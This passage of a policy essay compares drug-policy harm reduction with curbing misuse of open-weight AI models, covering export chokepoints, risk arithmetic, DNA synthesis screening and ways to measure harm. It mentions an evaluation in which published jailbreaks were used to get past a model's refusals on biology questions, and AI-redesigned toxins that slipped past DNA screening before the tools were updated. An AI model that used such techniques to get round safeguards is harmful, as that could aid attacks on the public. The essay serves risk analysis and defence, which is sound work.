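No published figures seem to show how many customers moved to open-weight models during the shutdown. It is reasonable to expect that some did, given how OxyContin users responded to losing the old pill. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 the following month, but they did so because of safety filters, not the directive. Companies that host open models could answer the question by publishing usage data for the weeks before and after 12 June.

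A restriction based on nationality also depends on customers being honest about who they are. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had found three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy programmer could reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so each account might have looked ordinary. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs on an industrial scale. If so, Fable's abilities reached the public partly through access that Anthropic's terms already forbade.

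### Chokepoints after the weights are public

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Stout, who opposes most such controls, explains why the model file is a poor target. Freely published software generally falls outside American export rules. Placing a developer on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties subject to export restrictions, limits what Americans may sell to the developer but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks rules about transactions and services have the best chance of surviving in court.

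Stout's preferred chokepoint is the company that sells access to a model, because it can see new accounts, payments and patterns of use. Restrictions there could make the next open model harder to build by distillation, but they do nothing about a model that people already run themselves. For GLM-5.3, the companies that rent out processors are a better chokepoint, because they can cut off customers whom investigators identify as criminals. Stout also cites a study which found that a 2007 American rule on exports to China cut imports of the targeted goods at first, but led Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the same technologies. Rules on processors may likewise push customers to foreign suppliers.

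### What friction can do

All of these measures create friction, meaning cost, delay or inconvenience that makes misuse harder but not impossible. How much friction helps depends on who does the damage. Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a tool if it were easy to get, and 100 of them are determined criminals. They face three obstacles, such as a missing download page, a refused card payment and an identity check on rented processors. If each obstacle deters 30% of the casual users who reach it but only 5% of the criminals, about 3,400 casual users and 86 criminals remain, a total reduction of about 65%.

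If everyone does the same amount of harm, the harm also falls by 65%. That assumption may be roughly right for fake sexual images, where much of the abuse probably comes from schoolchildren, former partners and other people with little patience for technical obstacles. If the 100 criminals do 90% of the harm, as might be the case with ransomware, the harm falls by only 19%. Removing download pages and payment services therefore seems more promising against image abuse than against hacking, where arrests and seized servers would do more to stop the few people who cause most of the harm.

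Friction can also do harm if it targets the wrong product. Reformulating OxyContin made the legal pill harder to misuse but left heroin as easy to get as before. The June directive had a similar effect on AI users, because it shut off models that Anthropic could monitor but left downloadable ones available. Checks on hosting, payment and rented processors instead make unmonitored models less convenient to use and leave monitored ones available.

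Even well-targeted restrictions tend to become less effective as suppliers adapt, as the methamphetamine laws did every few years. Hosting sites need to keep checking for renamed copies, and payment companies need to keep track of sellers who move to new addresses. Identity checks on rented processors will also become less useful as models shrink, so a government will benefit more from starting them now than from waiting for proof that they work.

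## Capabilities where one successful misuse could be catastrophic

Obstacles that turn away two-thirds of would-be abusers work well for a tool that makes fake sexual images, because each person turned away means fewer victims. They would be inadequate for a tool that helped people start a pandemic, because the remaining third might include someone who succeeds, and one success could kill millions.

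Drug harms happen thousands of times a year, so officials can judge a programme by its average effect. If it makes overdoses 80% less likely to kill, deaths in a city soon fall sharply, and if they don't, officials can change the programme. Officials can't adjust pandemic policy this way, because a single pandemic could be catastrophic and they can't observe thousands of them.

### The chance of at least one success

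Suppose that 200 people or groups a year attempt an attack that could kill a million people, and that each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63% a year. If defences cut each attacker's chance by 80%, to 0.1%, the yearly figure falls to about 18%. But over ten years there would be 2,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 86%.

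The defences are still well worth having, since they lower expected deaths from a million a year to 200,000. But no government could call the remaining risk acceptable. To bring the chance of a successful attack within ten years below 10%, defences would have to cut each attacker's chance of success by about 99%, which is more than any of the drug programmes achieved.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many people would try.

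| Attackers a year | Ten-year chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 5% |
| 20 | 63% | 18% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Reducing the number of attackers from 200 to 20 does more good than making each one 80% less likely to succeed. This is the main argument for restricting access to such capabilities, because policies that don't restrict access do little to reduce the number of capable attackers. If wider access increased that number fivefold, it would cancel the 80% cut in each attacker's chance of success.

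Nobody knows how many terrorists would pursue biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology that is easy to adapt, and that many anticipated AI threats remain hypothetical. That suggests few would choose biology. However, Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations. These claims can both be true, since asking a chatbot for help with a raid is far easier than growing a pathogen. If a model made the biology much easier, the historical pattern would be less reassuring.

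The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers who use the same model and face the same defences will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defences have a hole, which gives each attacker a 1% chance of success, and a 90% chance that they have none and everyone fails. The average chance per attacker is still 0.1%, but the yearly chance of at least one success is now about 9% instead of 18%. If the hole either lasts all ten years or never exists, the ten-year chance is about 10% instead of 86%. The expected number of catastrophes is the same, because if the hole exists there will be about two a year. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of any catastrophe and understates the chance of several. In practice a government would tighten its defences after the first catastrophe, but imitators might also appear.

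Past experience is little help in improving risk estimates. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios before assigning probabilities to them.

### What evaluators know about models and biology

A 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest found that language models gave no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts it with recent research that suggests a greater risk. The studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so better models may not fully explain the difference.

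The most useful public test of safeguards on open-weight models is CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, which included a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models did, and in greater detail. Published jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals, often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test gives little indication of how much an attacker would gain.

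On a separate set of olympiad-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, while three American models scored between 79.0% and 83.0%. The gap in general scientific knowledge is fairly small, although short exam answers are a poor guide to laboratory skill. The American models also had their developers' filters switched on during the safeguard tests. CAISI treats its results for open models as a lower bound on misuse because it only varied the wording of requests and didn't remove the models' tendency to refuse.

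*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper, Juelich and others, Belfer Center, October 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack will happen. Casper explained the main ones in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. Casper expects the first to involve biology, chemistry or hacking, and to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

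That prediction excludes only well-protected closed models, so an attack that confirmed it would not show that open weights were the problem. The threshold is also far below the million deaths in the calculation above. The $6 billion theft from Binance in October caused enough damage to pass it, although theft for profit isn't terrorism. The prediction still implies that better safeguards on closed models prevent an attack only while no open model offers the attacker similar help.

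### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. The purchase of synthetic DNA, which laboratories routinely order online, is one of the few points at which a company can detect a possible attack in advance. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed that the technology could be misused, and private organisations developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s.

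AI makes this barrier more necessary, but can also weaken it. Protein-design software can rewrite a known toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its predicted shape stays much the same. In 2023, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, working with the protein designer David Baker, sent rewritten versions of one toxin to four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all of them passed screening, according to The Tech (2025). Microsoft then worked with suppliers of screening software to update their tools. The study appeared in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

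In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the sequences judged most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. That figure leaves out the other sequences, so it is not strictly comparable with the first result, but the improvement is clearly large. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting entirely new proteins of concern will be a significant challenge, since current screening looks for known ones.

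This repair went better than most software repairs because only a handful of companies supply the screening tools. A fix reaches many DNA orders without thousands of laboratories having to install anything. But one weakness had affected several suppliers at once, which makes it doubtful that their tools fail independently.

### The law on screening

In the United States, screening rules have so far depended on federal research money. The government attached conditions to that money in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace them. The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026. Under it, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main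 duties:

- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

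The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the order that led to it. That delay is several times as long as the time by which open models have recently trailed closed ones.

The larger weakness is that the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve customers bound by the policy may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that serves only private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*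 (2026). The AI companies have some interest in a safeguard that others would have to operate, but the manufacturers who would operate it signed too.

Biosecurity researchers welcomed the November policy with reservations. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories and that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. The policy also applies only within the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American market-access requirements could lead foreign suppliers to screen anyway, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

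*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, someone who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being stopped. That falls short of the 80% cut in the calculation, and a real attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The strategy therefore also calls for keeping attackers unsure which suppliers don't screen.

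### Finding and containing an outbreak

If an attack gets past screening, the damage depends on how soon someone notices and how well prepared the response is. Suppose infections double every four days. Detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier means five fewer doublings, so the response begins with one thirty-second as many infections. Early detection can therefore reduce the harm by much more than the 80% reduction assumed for the attackers' odds, if health services can act on the warning.

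*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides biological defence into prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and resilience. Being able to contain an outbreak could also deter attackers who don't fear punishment, since they still want the attack to work. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness against both natural and deliberate pandemics. Stockpiled masks and other protective equipment can help in the first days of an outbreak, before there is a vaccine for a new disease.

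Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, centres on measures that help whether or not a threat comes from AI. Governments can already screen orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to probe for gaps, without controlling AI development. A ward that can isolate patients, for example, is useful against influenza every winter. Restrictions on AI models do nothing about a natural pandemic, a laboratory accident or an attacker who never used AI, and once a model's weights are public, only the barriers outside the model remain.

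Delay also achieves little here unless defenders use the time. If a restriction stopped all 200 attackers for one year and then lapsed, the ten-year chance of a catastrophe in the example would fall only from 86% to about 83%.

These are good reasons to build the outer barriers whatever happens with AI, but they don't show that the barriers are strong enough to justify publishing a model that would greatly increase the number of capable attackers. While a model stays closed, the outer barriers add to the developer's monitoring instead of replacing it. The resilience argument is therefore much stronger for capabilities that are already public than for those that aren't.

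### Where harm reduction fits

Harm reduction works best when one successful misuse does limited damage, because society can then absorb failures and learn from them. It also depends on whether defenders can deploy protection before most attackers adopt the capability, and whether misuse still requires something that a supplier controls. The table rates five capabilities on these criteria. The ratings are judgements, and better defences could change them.

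| Capability | Damage from one success | Time defenders need | Barriers outside the model | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | Severe for the victim | Days to remove an image | Hosting, payment, platforms | Good |
| Phishing | One person or firm, usually | Weeks to months | Email filters, banks | Good |
| Hacking ordinary organisations | One organisation and its customers | Days for browsers, months for hospitals | Updates, backups | Fair |
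| Hacking power or water systems | A whole region | Years | Manual operation, restart drills | Poor until operators prepare |
| Making a pathogen | Possibly millions of deaths | Years for some defences | DNA screening, materials, laboratory skill | Poor on its own |

The ratings matter most before release, when a developer or government can still decide whether and how to release a model. *Beyond the Binary* finds no commonly adopted standard for when developers should publish advanced models, and proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessment. Criteria like these could help set the tiers.

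Restrictions on release would have to apply to the whole model, because a general-purpose model is a single file. A developer can't publish its ability to write marketing emails and withhold its knowledge of virology, except by removing that knowledge in training, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking. So the release decision has to be based on the most dangerous thing the model can do, even if almost everyone would use it for something harmless.

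## How to tell whether harm reduction is working

A government that defends hospitals and power grids against AI models it can't recall will need to know whether the damage is falling. Drug officials have faced the same problem for decades, and they often measured the wrong thing because it was easier to count.

### Use and harm as goals

In 1989 the US government made reducing overall drug use the highest priority of its drug policy. Its targets were usually a 10% cut within two years and a 50% cut within ten. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) compared this goal with reducing the harm caused by drugs and by drug policy. The government's own figures showed that use and harm could move in opposite directions. The number of cocaine users fell steeply in a household survey, while cocaine cases in emergency rooms rose dramatically. Fewer than 4% of people who had used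 cocaine in the year before the 1991 survey had sought emergency care for their drug use, so a small group of heavy users could account for the rise.

The same programme can pass one test and fail the other. Take the invented market from earlier, in which 1,000 people use a drug 100,000 times a year and the heaviest 500 account for 95,000 of those uses. If treatment cut the heavy users' consumption by 40% but nobody quit, officials who counted users would call the programme a failure. Yet total use would fall by 38%, and harm probably by at least as much. Caulkins and Reuter describe the reverse case, in which prosecuting pregnant women for passing drugs to their babies may discourage some drug use but may also keep women who go on using away from prenatal care.

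Even "drug use" can be measured in several ways, and each favors a different policy. Officials who want fewer users will concentrate on occasional users, who find it easiest to stop, while those who want people to consume less will treat heavy users. Cocaine treatment seems to have reduced consumption enough while it lasted to be more cost-effective than enforcement, even if every patient later relapsed. Officials who want people to spend less on drugs have little reason to drive up prices, because many users would keep buying at the higher price.

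Caulkins and Reuter recommend minimising total harm, with reducing drug use as a main way to do it. But they concede that data on harm are even worse than data on use, and that neither goal is a good measure of a government's performance, because so much lies outside its control. Voters can more fairly judge a government on something it does, such as offering treatment to everyone who asks.

Counting downloads of a hacking model is as poor a measure of whether harm reduction is working as counting drug users. A programme that secured every small hospital would look like a failure by that measure, because downloads would keep rising.

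### One number for many harms

Caulkins and Reuter thought nobody could add up the harms of drugs, because no common unit covers both battered children and burglaries. Britain's Home Office tried to do it with money as the unit. *Measuring the harm from illegal drugs using the Drug Harm Index* (MacDonald, Tinsley and colleagues, 2005) describes the resulting index, which covered 19 harms, from new HIV infections to shoplifting. For each harm, officials multiplied the number of cases by the estimated cost to society of one case. They then weighted each harm's yearly growth by its share of the total cost and added the results. The index was 100 in 1998 and 102.9 in 2003.

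In 2003 theft, burglary and robbery made up about 68% of the index, deaths about 22% and new HIV infections 1.5%. With those weights, a 20% rise in deaths would add about 4.4% to the index, but a 25% fall in burglaries of businesses would take off about 4.5%, so the index would fall slightly if both happened in the same year. *Indexes as a Metric for Drug and Alcohol Policy Evaluation and Assessment* cites a 2009 warning by Ritter that a change in one indicator can hide an opposite change in another. A needle programme that halved HIV infections among people who inject would lower the index by less than 1%, so officials who relied on the index would hardly notice one of harm reduction's best results.

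MacDonald and colleagues knew that the index hid such changes and advised reading it alongside a "basket" of separate indicators. The index had fallen to 68.8 by 2006, according to the Home Office's *Measuring the harm from illegal drugs* (2009). Because crime dominates the weights, much of that fall probably came from a drop in crime, which can happen for reasons unrelated to drug policy, such as better car locks. The Home Office had no yearly figures for the share of crimes that were drug-related, so it could not easily tell a fall in drug-related crime from a fall in other crime.

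The underlying cost estimates were also rough. Roberts, Bewley-Taylor and Trace (2006), in *Monitoring Drug Policy Outcomes*, report that the Home Office's estimate of the cost of hard drugs in England and Wales ranged from £10.1 billion to £17.4 billion, because estimates of the number of problem users ranged from about 281,000 to 506,000. Such studies usually leave out the cost of the policies, which makes them a poor guide to choosing between policies.

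In 2011, Caulkins and colleagues made a more basic objection to scores that rank drugs by harm. Someone has to decide how much a death counts relative to an addiction or a robbery, and experts have no special authority to decide that for everyone else. The harm also depends on the policy, since heroin from a clinic does less damage than heroin from the street. They proposed a table with a column for each kind of harm and a row for each drug under each policy, to show policymakers the trade-offs. The psychiatrist David Nutt, who led the work they criticised, replied that the ranking was imperfect but "good enough to be useful" (Medical Xpress (2011)).

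Nutt has a point if the aim is a rough overview. But an AI harm index would have to score a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl on the same scale as a day without a working hospital. A table that lists harms separately leaves that comparison to officials whom voters can remove.

### Oregon's Measure 110

Officials can misjudge why harm changed even when they measure it well. In November 2020, Oregon voters passed Measure 110, which ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug and promised more money for treatment. It took effect in February 2021. That year the state's overdose death rate rose by about 50%, and in 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again.

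Researchers have tried to estimate how many people would have died without Oregon's drug decriminalization measure. Most use a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states chosen so that its death rate tracked Oregon's before the change. The estimated effect is the gap between the two death rates afterwards. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, estimated that the measure caused 181 extra deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%. Joshi and colleagues used a similar method the next year and detected no change.

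Neither study fully accounted for fentanyl, which spread across the United States from east to west over several years. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured its arrival by the share of police drug samples that contained it. That share jumped in New England in 2014 and in Oregon in the first half of 2021, when Measure 110 also took effect. Without adjusting for fentanyl, the paper found 1.83 extra deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year, or roughly 310 deaths over two years. After the adjustment the extra deaths disappeared, with a margin of error from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more. According to Scientific American, fentanyl alone should have raised Oregon's death rate from 11 to 18 per 100,000 by late 2022, which almost exactly matches the actual increase.

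Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026) reopened the question in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, using data up to 2023. They estimate about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon, and suspect that the fentanyl adjustment had partly removed the law's effect. Suppose police send 1,000 samples to laboratories and 200 contain fentanyl, a share of 20%. If officers stop arresting people for possession and send in half as many samples of other drugs, the share rises to 33% even though there is no more fentanyl on the street. Adjusting for that rise would blame fentanyl for deaths that decriminalisation may have caused. Hall and colleagues still found more deaths when they used other measures of fentanyl.

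| Study | Period | Estimated effect on deaths in Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer | 2021 | 181 more |
| Joshi and colleagues | First year | No change detected |
| Zoorob and colleagues, adjusted for fentanyl | 2021–2022 | Between 289 fewer and 117 more |
| Hall and colleagues | 2021–2023 | About 1,186 more |

City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People* argues that the evidence settles whether decriminalisation raised deaths, because Hall and colleagues found no equivalent rise in California, Nevada or Idaho, although fentanyl reached all three at about the same time as Oregon. Reason's *No, a new study does not 'lay to rest' the debate* (2026) replies that deaths per person rose at least as much in Alaska and West Virginia, which did not decriminalise drugs. Reason's *Did decriminalizing drugs lead to more deaths in Washington and Oregon?* (2026) reports that Benjamin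 Hansen himself attributes most of the rise in those two states to fentanyl and says the paper "restarts the debate".

Deaths did not fall as supporters had hoped, and the newest evidence on balance suggests that they rose, though nobody can yet say by how much. The results also test only half of the policy, because Oregon didn't pay out most of the treatment money until after August 2022.

AI policy could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a government had sent security teams to small hospitals in September 2026, a few weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Breaches rose in October, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the teams look useless. Adjusting for the share of attacks that involved AI could cause the same trouble as adjusting for fentanyl's share. If the teams mostly stopped attacks that didn't involve AI, AI's share of the remaining attacks would rise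 even if the number of AI attacks did not.

A fall in deaths can also mislead, because the program being judged may not have caused it. Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026) reports that naloxone use did not rise relative to the number of overdoses during the national fall in overdose deaths that followed 2023. A city that handed out more naloxone that year could still have claimed credit for the fall.

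The best remedy is to choose at random which hospitals get help first, since no government can help them all at once. The hospitals still waiting then face the same new models and criminals. If 10% of small hospitals suffer a serious breach each year and the help halves that rate, a trial would need about 430 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large country could run a trial of that size, but a small one would have to run it jointly with others.

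### A steady share of a growing total

By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the 2025 total, while the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. At that rate, attackers exploited about 1,400 flaws in 2026 and fewer than 700 in 2025, so the number of exploited flaws at least doubled even though the share held steady. The 2026 number may still grow, because attackers sometimes take months to use a flaw.

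The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found and reported. It also rises when defenders search hard, as Project Glasswing's partners did, before anyone has been harmed or protected.

The number of exploited flaws is more useful, but it does not measure damage either. The two PHP flaws behind the October emergency count as two entries out of 100,000, though most websites run on PHP. Suppose attackers use each of 700 flaws against an average of 20 organisations, for 14,000 victims. If they exploit 1,400 flaws the next year, but faster updates cut the average to eight, the number of victims falls by 20% to 11,200. If updates slow instead and the average rises to 30, there are 42,000 victims, yet the share of flaws exploited is 1.4% in all three cases.

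### Losses, outages, recovery and help

Money lost is closer to what people care about, and it lets officials compare a fraud with a ransomware attack. But a few enormous thefts can dominate the total. Suppose 2,000 small firms and clinics lose $200,000 each in a year, or $400 million in all. The $6 billion theft from Binance is 15 times as large. A programme that halved the small victims' losses would lower the combined total by only about 3%. Officials should therefore report the largest cases separately and publish the median loss as well. Companies also have reasons to hide losses, and insurers see only the losses of customers they insure.

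Service outages are hard to hide because patients notice when a hospital turns ambulances away, and local newspapers report it. Officials can measure an outage by multiplying its length in hours by the number of people who depended on the service, without establishing whether the attacker used AI. This measure doesn't cover the theft of medical records or the spread of fake sexual images, which need their own measures.

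Time to recovery shows whether backups and response teams work, but its average can rise when defences improve. If 100 minor attacks each stop an organisation for two days and 20 serious ones each stop an organisation for 20 days, the total is 600 days of disruption and the average is five. If better defences then prevent 80 of the minor attacks, the total falls to 440 days but the average rises to 11. An official who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that recovery had become more than twice as slow. Using the total or comparing similar attacks avoids this mistake. The count also has to include organisations that are still offline or have closed for good, or it will miss the slowest recoveries.

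The number of victims helped has the opposite weakness, since it rises when attacks rise. In the earlier example, responders can handle 100 cases a month. If breaches doubled from 90 to 180, they would help ten more victims than before, but only 56% of those who needed help. The share of victims who get help within a day is therefore a better measure, and a government can improve it directly by paying for more responders.

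Success against one harm may also be weak evidence of success against another. Vital City's *Putting More Humility in Harm Reduction* gives the example of designated drivers, who prevent crashes but may do nothing about violence between students who never drive. Likewise, email filters that stop phishing won't protect a water company whose control panel is open to the internet.

### What incident databases leave out

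Public databases of AI incidents are an unreliable measure of total harm because most of their entries come from news reports or from companies that choose to disclose a problem. The number of entries is the number of real incidents multiplied by the share that gets reported. If real incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 a year while the reported share rose from 10% to 20%, new entries would rise from 100 to 160 a year. A new law requiring companies to report incidents could cause such a rise on its own.

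The bias also varies between kinds of incident. Journalists are more likely to cover a crime if it involves AI, but a teenager whose classmates share fake images of her may tell nobody. A company that runs a closed model can see misuse in its logs and report it publicly, but nobody has logs from a model on a criminal's own machine. Counting entries would tend to make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, so it could lead policymakers to choose the wrong restrictions.

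Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population, such as people who use heroin, by comparing two incomplete lists. If one database holds 200 AI incidents, another holds 150 and 30 appear in both, the second contains 15% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, there were about 1,000 in total. The method assumes that the lists are independent. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap more than independent ones would, so the estimate will be too low.

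A regular survey would be more reliable. The British index took its household burglary figures from a survey that asks people about crimes against them, including ones they never reported to the police. A government could ask the same few thousand schools, clinics and firms every year about breaches, losses and days offline, and promise not to publish their names.

Researchers can introduce bias too. Vital City describes how Analisa Packham was attacked on social media and in public health journals after linking needle exchanges to overdose deaths, though her work compared well technically with studies that had more popular findings. If researchers learn that an unwelcome result will damage their careers, the published evidence will favour whatever the field already believes. Paying for evaluations in advance and publishing them whatever they find would help.

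### Disasters that have not happened

Nobody can measure protection against an engineered pandemic by counting pandemics. Two years without one are very weak evidence that a government's defences work.

If disasters arrive at random at a steady average rate, then after 24 months without one, the 95% upper bound on that rate is still about 0.125 a month, or three every two years. The chance of seeing none in 24 months at a rate of *r* a month is e^(−24*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ 24. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of periods without an event. To bring the bound down to one disaster a century, a country would have to go 300 years without one.

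A short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a policy is working. Suppose a catastrophe happens on average once in 20 years under one policy and once in a century under another. The chance of two years without one is about 90% under the first policy and 98% under the second. Someone who initially thought the two policies equally likely to be in place should, after two such years, put the probability of the safer one at only about 52%.

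The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which each stronger open model may change, so the months before GLM-5.3 came out provide little evidence about the danger since. Lambert argued that an accidental open release of Mythos would have left the world "more or less fine", citing how little had changed in the month or so after GLM-5.3's release. But one month without a given kind of disaster is still consistent with a rate of up to about three a month. "Fine" is also too vague to score, as Lambert has since admitted, and so is podcast host Rob Wiblin's April warning, which Lambert quotes, that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

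Tests can supply the evidence that quiet years don't. If inspectors send 50 disguised orders for dangerous DNA and the suppliers catch every one, the upper bound on the share they miss is about 6% by the same rule. If they catch all of 300 orders, it falls to 1%. Inspectors could send 300 orders in a few weeks, whereas 300 quiet months take 25 years. The result applies only to the kinds of order the inspectors thought of, so they need to keep inventing new ones, preferably with help from people who have tried to get past the screening.

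Drills can test how quickly a hospital would recover from an attack. The hospital can switch off its record system without telling staff the day in advance, restore it from backups and time how long it takes before doctors can safely admit patients. If the plan allows five days and the drill takes 12, the hospital finds out before a real attack endangers patients. A hospital that chooses an easy day, or tests only its newest system, will overestimate how quickly it can recover, so someone from outside should choose both the day and the system. After every attack, officials should also compare the real recovery time with the drilled one, and make the drills harder if real recoveries consistently take longer.

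### A short scorecard

Officials should keep the measures separate, as in the table that Caulkins and colleagues proposed, and record them for places with a programme and comparable places without one. They should also decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, they might agree to change course if, after two years, protected hospitals lose as many days to attacks as unprotected ones. Downloads, recorded flaws and database entries are useful background, but officials should not use them to judge whether the programme is working.

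| Measure | Sign of success | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, with the largest thefts listed separately | Total and median both fall | Victims hide losses |
| Hours of lost essential services, times people affected | Falls | Omits stolen data and fake images |
| Total days to recovery | Falls | Closed organisations drop out of the count |
| Share of victims helped within a day | Rises | Omits victims who never ask |
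| Disguised DNA orders caught | Nearly all | Real attackers may try something new |
| Recovery time in surprise drills | Falls, and matches real attacks | Organisations choose easy tests |
| Cost of the policy, including legitimate users blocked | Small beside the damage prevented | Officials often leave it out |

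## Whether accepting harm reduction weakens the will to prevent the next spread

A programme to protect hospitals could meet every target on such a scorecard and still leave a country worse off if its success made politicians less willing to stop the next dangerous capability from spreading. This would be an example of policy crowding-out, in which support for one remedy falls because a government has adopted or offered another. Unlike risk compensation, crowding-out can happen without anyone using AI more carelessly, if politicians conclude that the problem is under control.

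Even a slight weakening of prevention could matter if the next capability is much worse than the last. Suppose models already in circulation will cause $100 million of damage, and a harm reduction programme cuts that to $60 million. The next capability would cause $1 billion of damage if it spread, and governments have a 30% chance of stopping it. If the programme made them complacent and the chance fell to 26%, the expected damage from the next capability would rise by $40 million, cancelling the gain. The programme's defences would probably also help a little against the next capability. If they cut its damage by 10%, the chance of stopping it would have to fall below about 18% for the programme to do more harm than good.

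### The wrong message

Opponents of needle exchange argue that people will take it as official approval of drug use. In Mind Matters' *The Dismaying Harms of "Harm Reduction"*, Wesley J. Smith of the Discovery Institute uses San Francisco to make this case. Clinics there once gave out a clean needle only in return for a used one, but later dropped that condition. In 2015 his wife, a journalist, left a clinic with a "starter kit" of 20 needles. Smith blames such policies for dirty needles in playgrounds and the collapse of the shopping district. But he does not compare San Francisco with other cities, and housing costs and the pandemic could explain much of the decline.

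If potential users took needle exchanges as approval of drug use, more people would start injecting where exchanges opened. Reviews for the US National Academies and the World Health Organization found no convincing evidence of this. The similar fear that HPV vaccination would encourage sex was also unfounded. The best evidence on the other side is Packham's disputed finding that opioid deaths rose where needle exchanges opened.

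The political version of the argument is that voters and officials will stop trying to keep drugs scarce. Australia is a good counterexample, because it broke up heroin-smuggling networks while users had good access to treatment and clean needles. Oregon went further than harm reduction with Measure 110, but its legislature made possession a crime again within four years.

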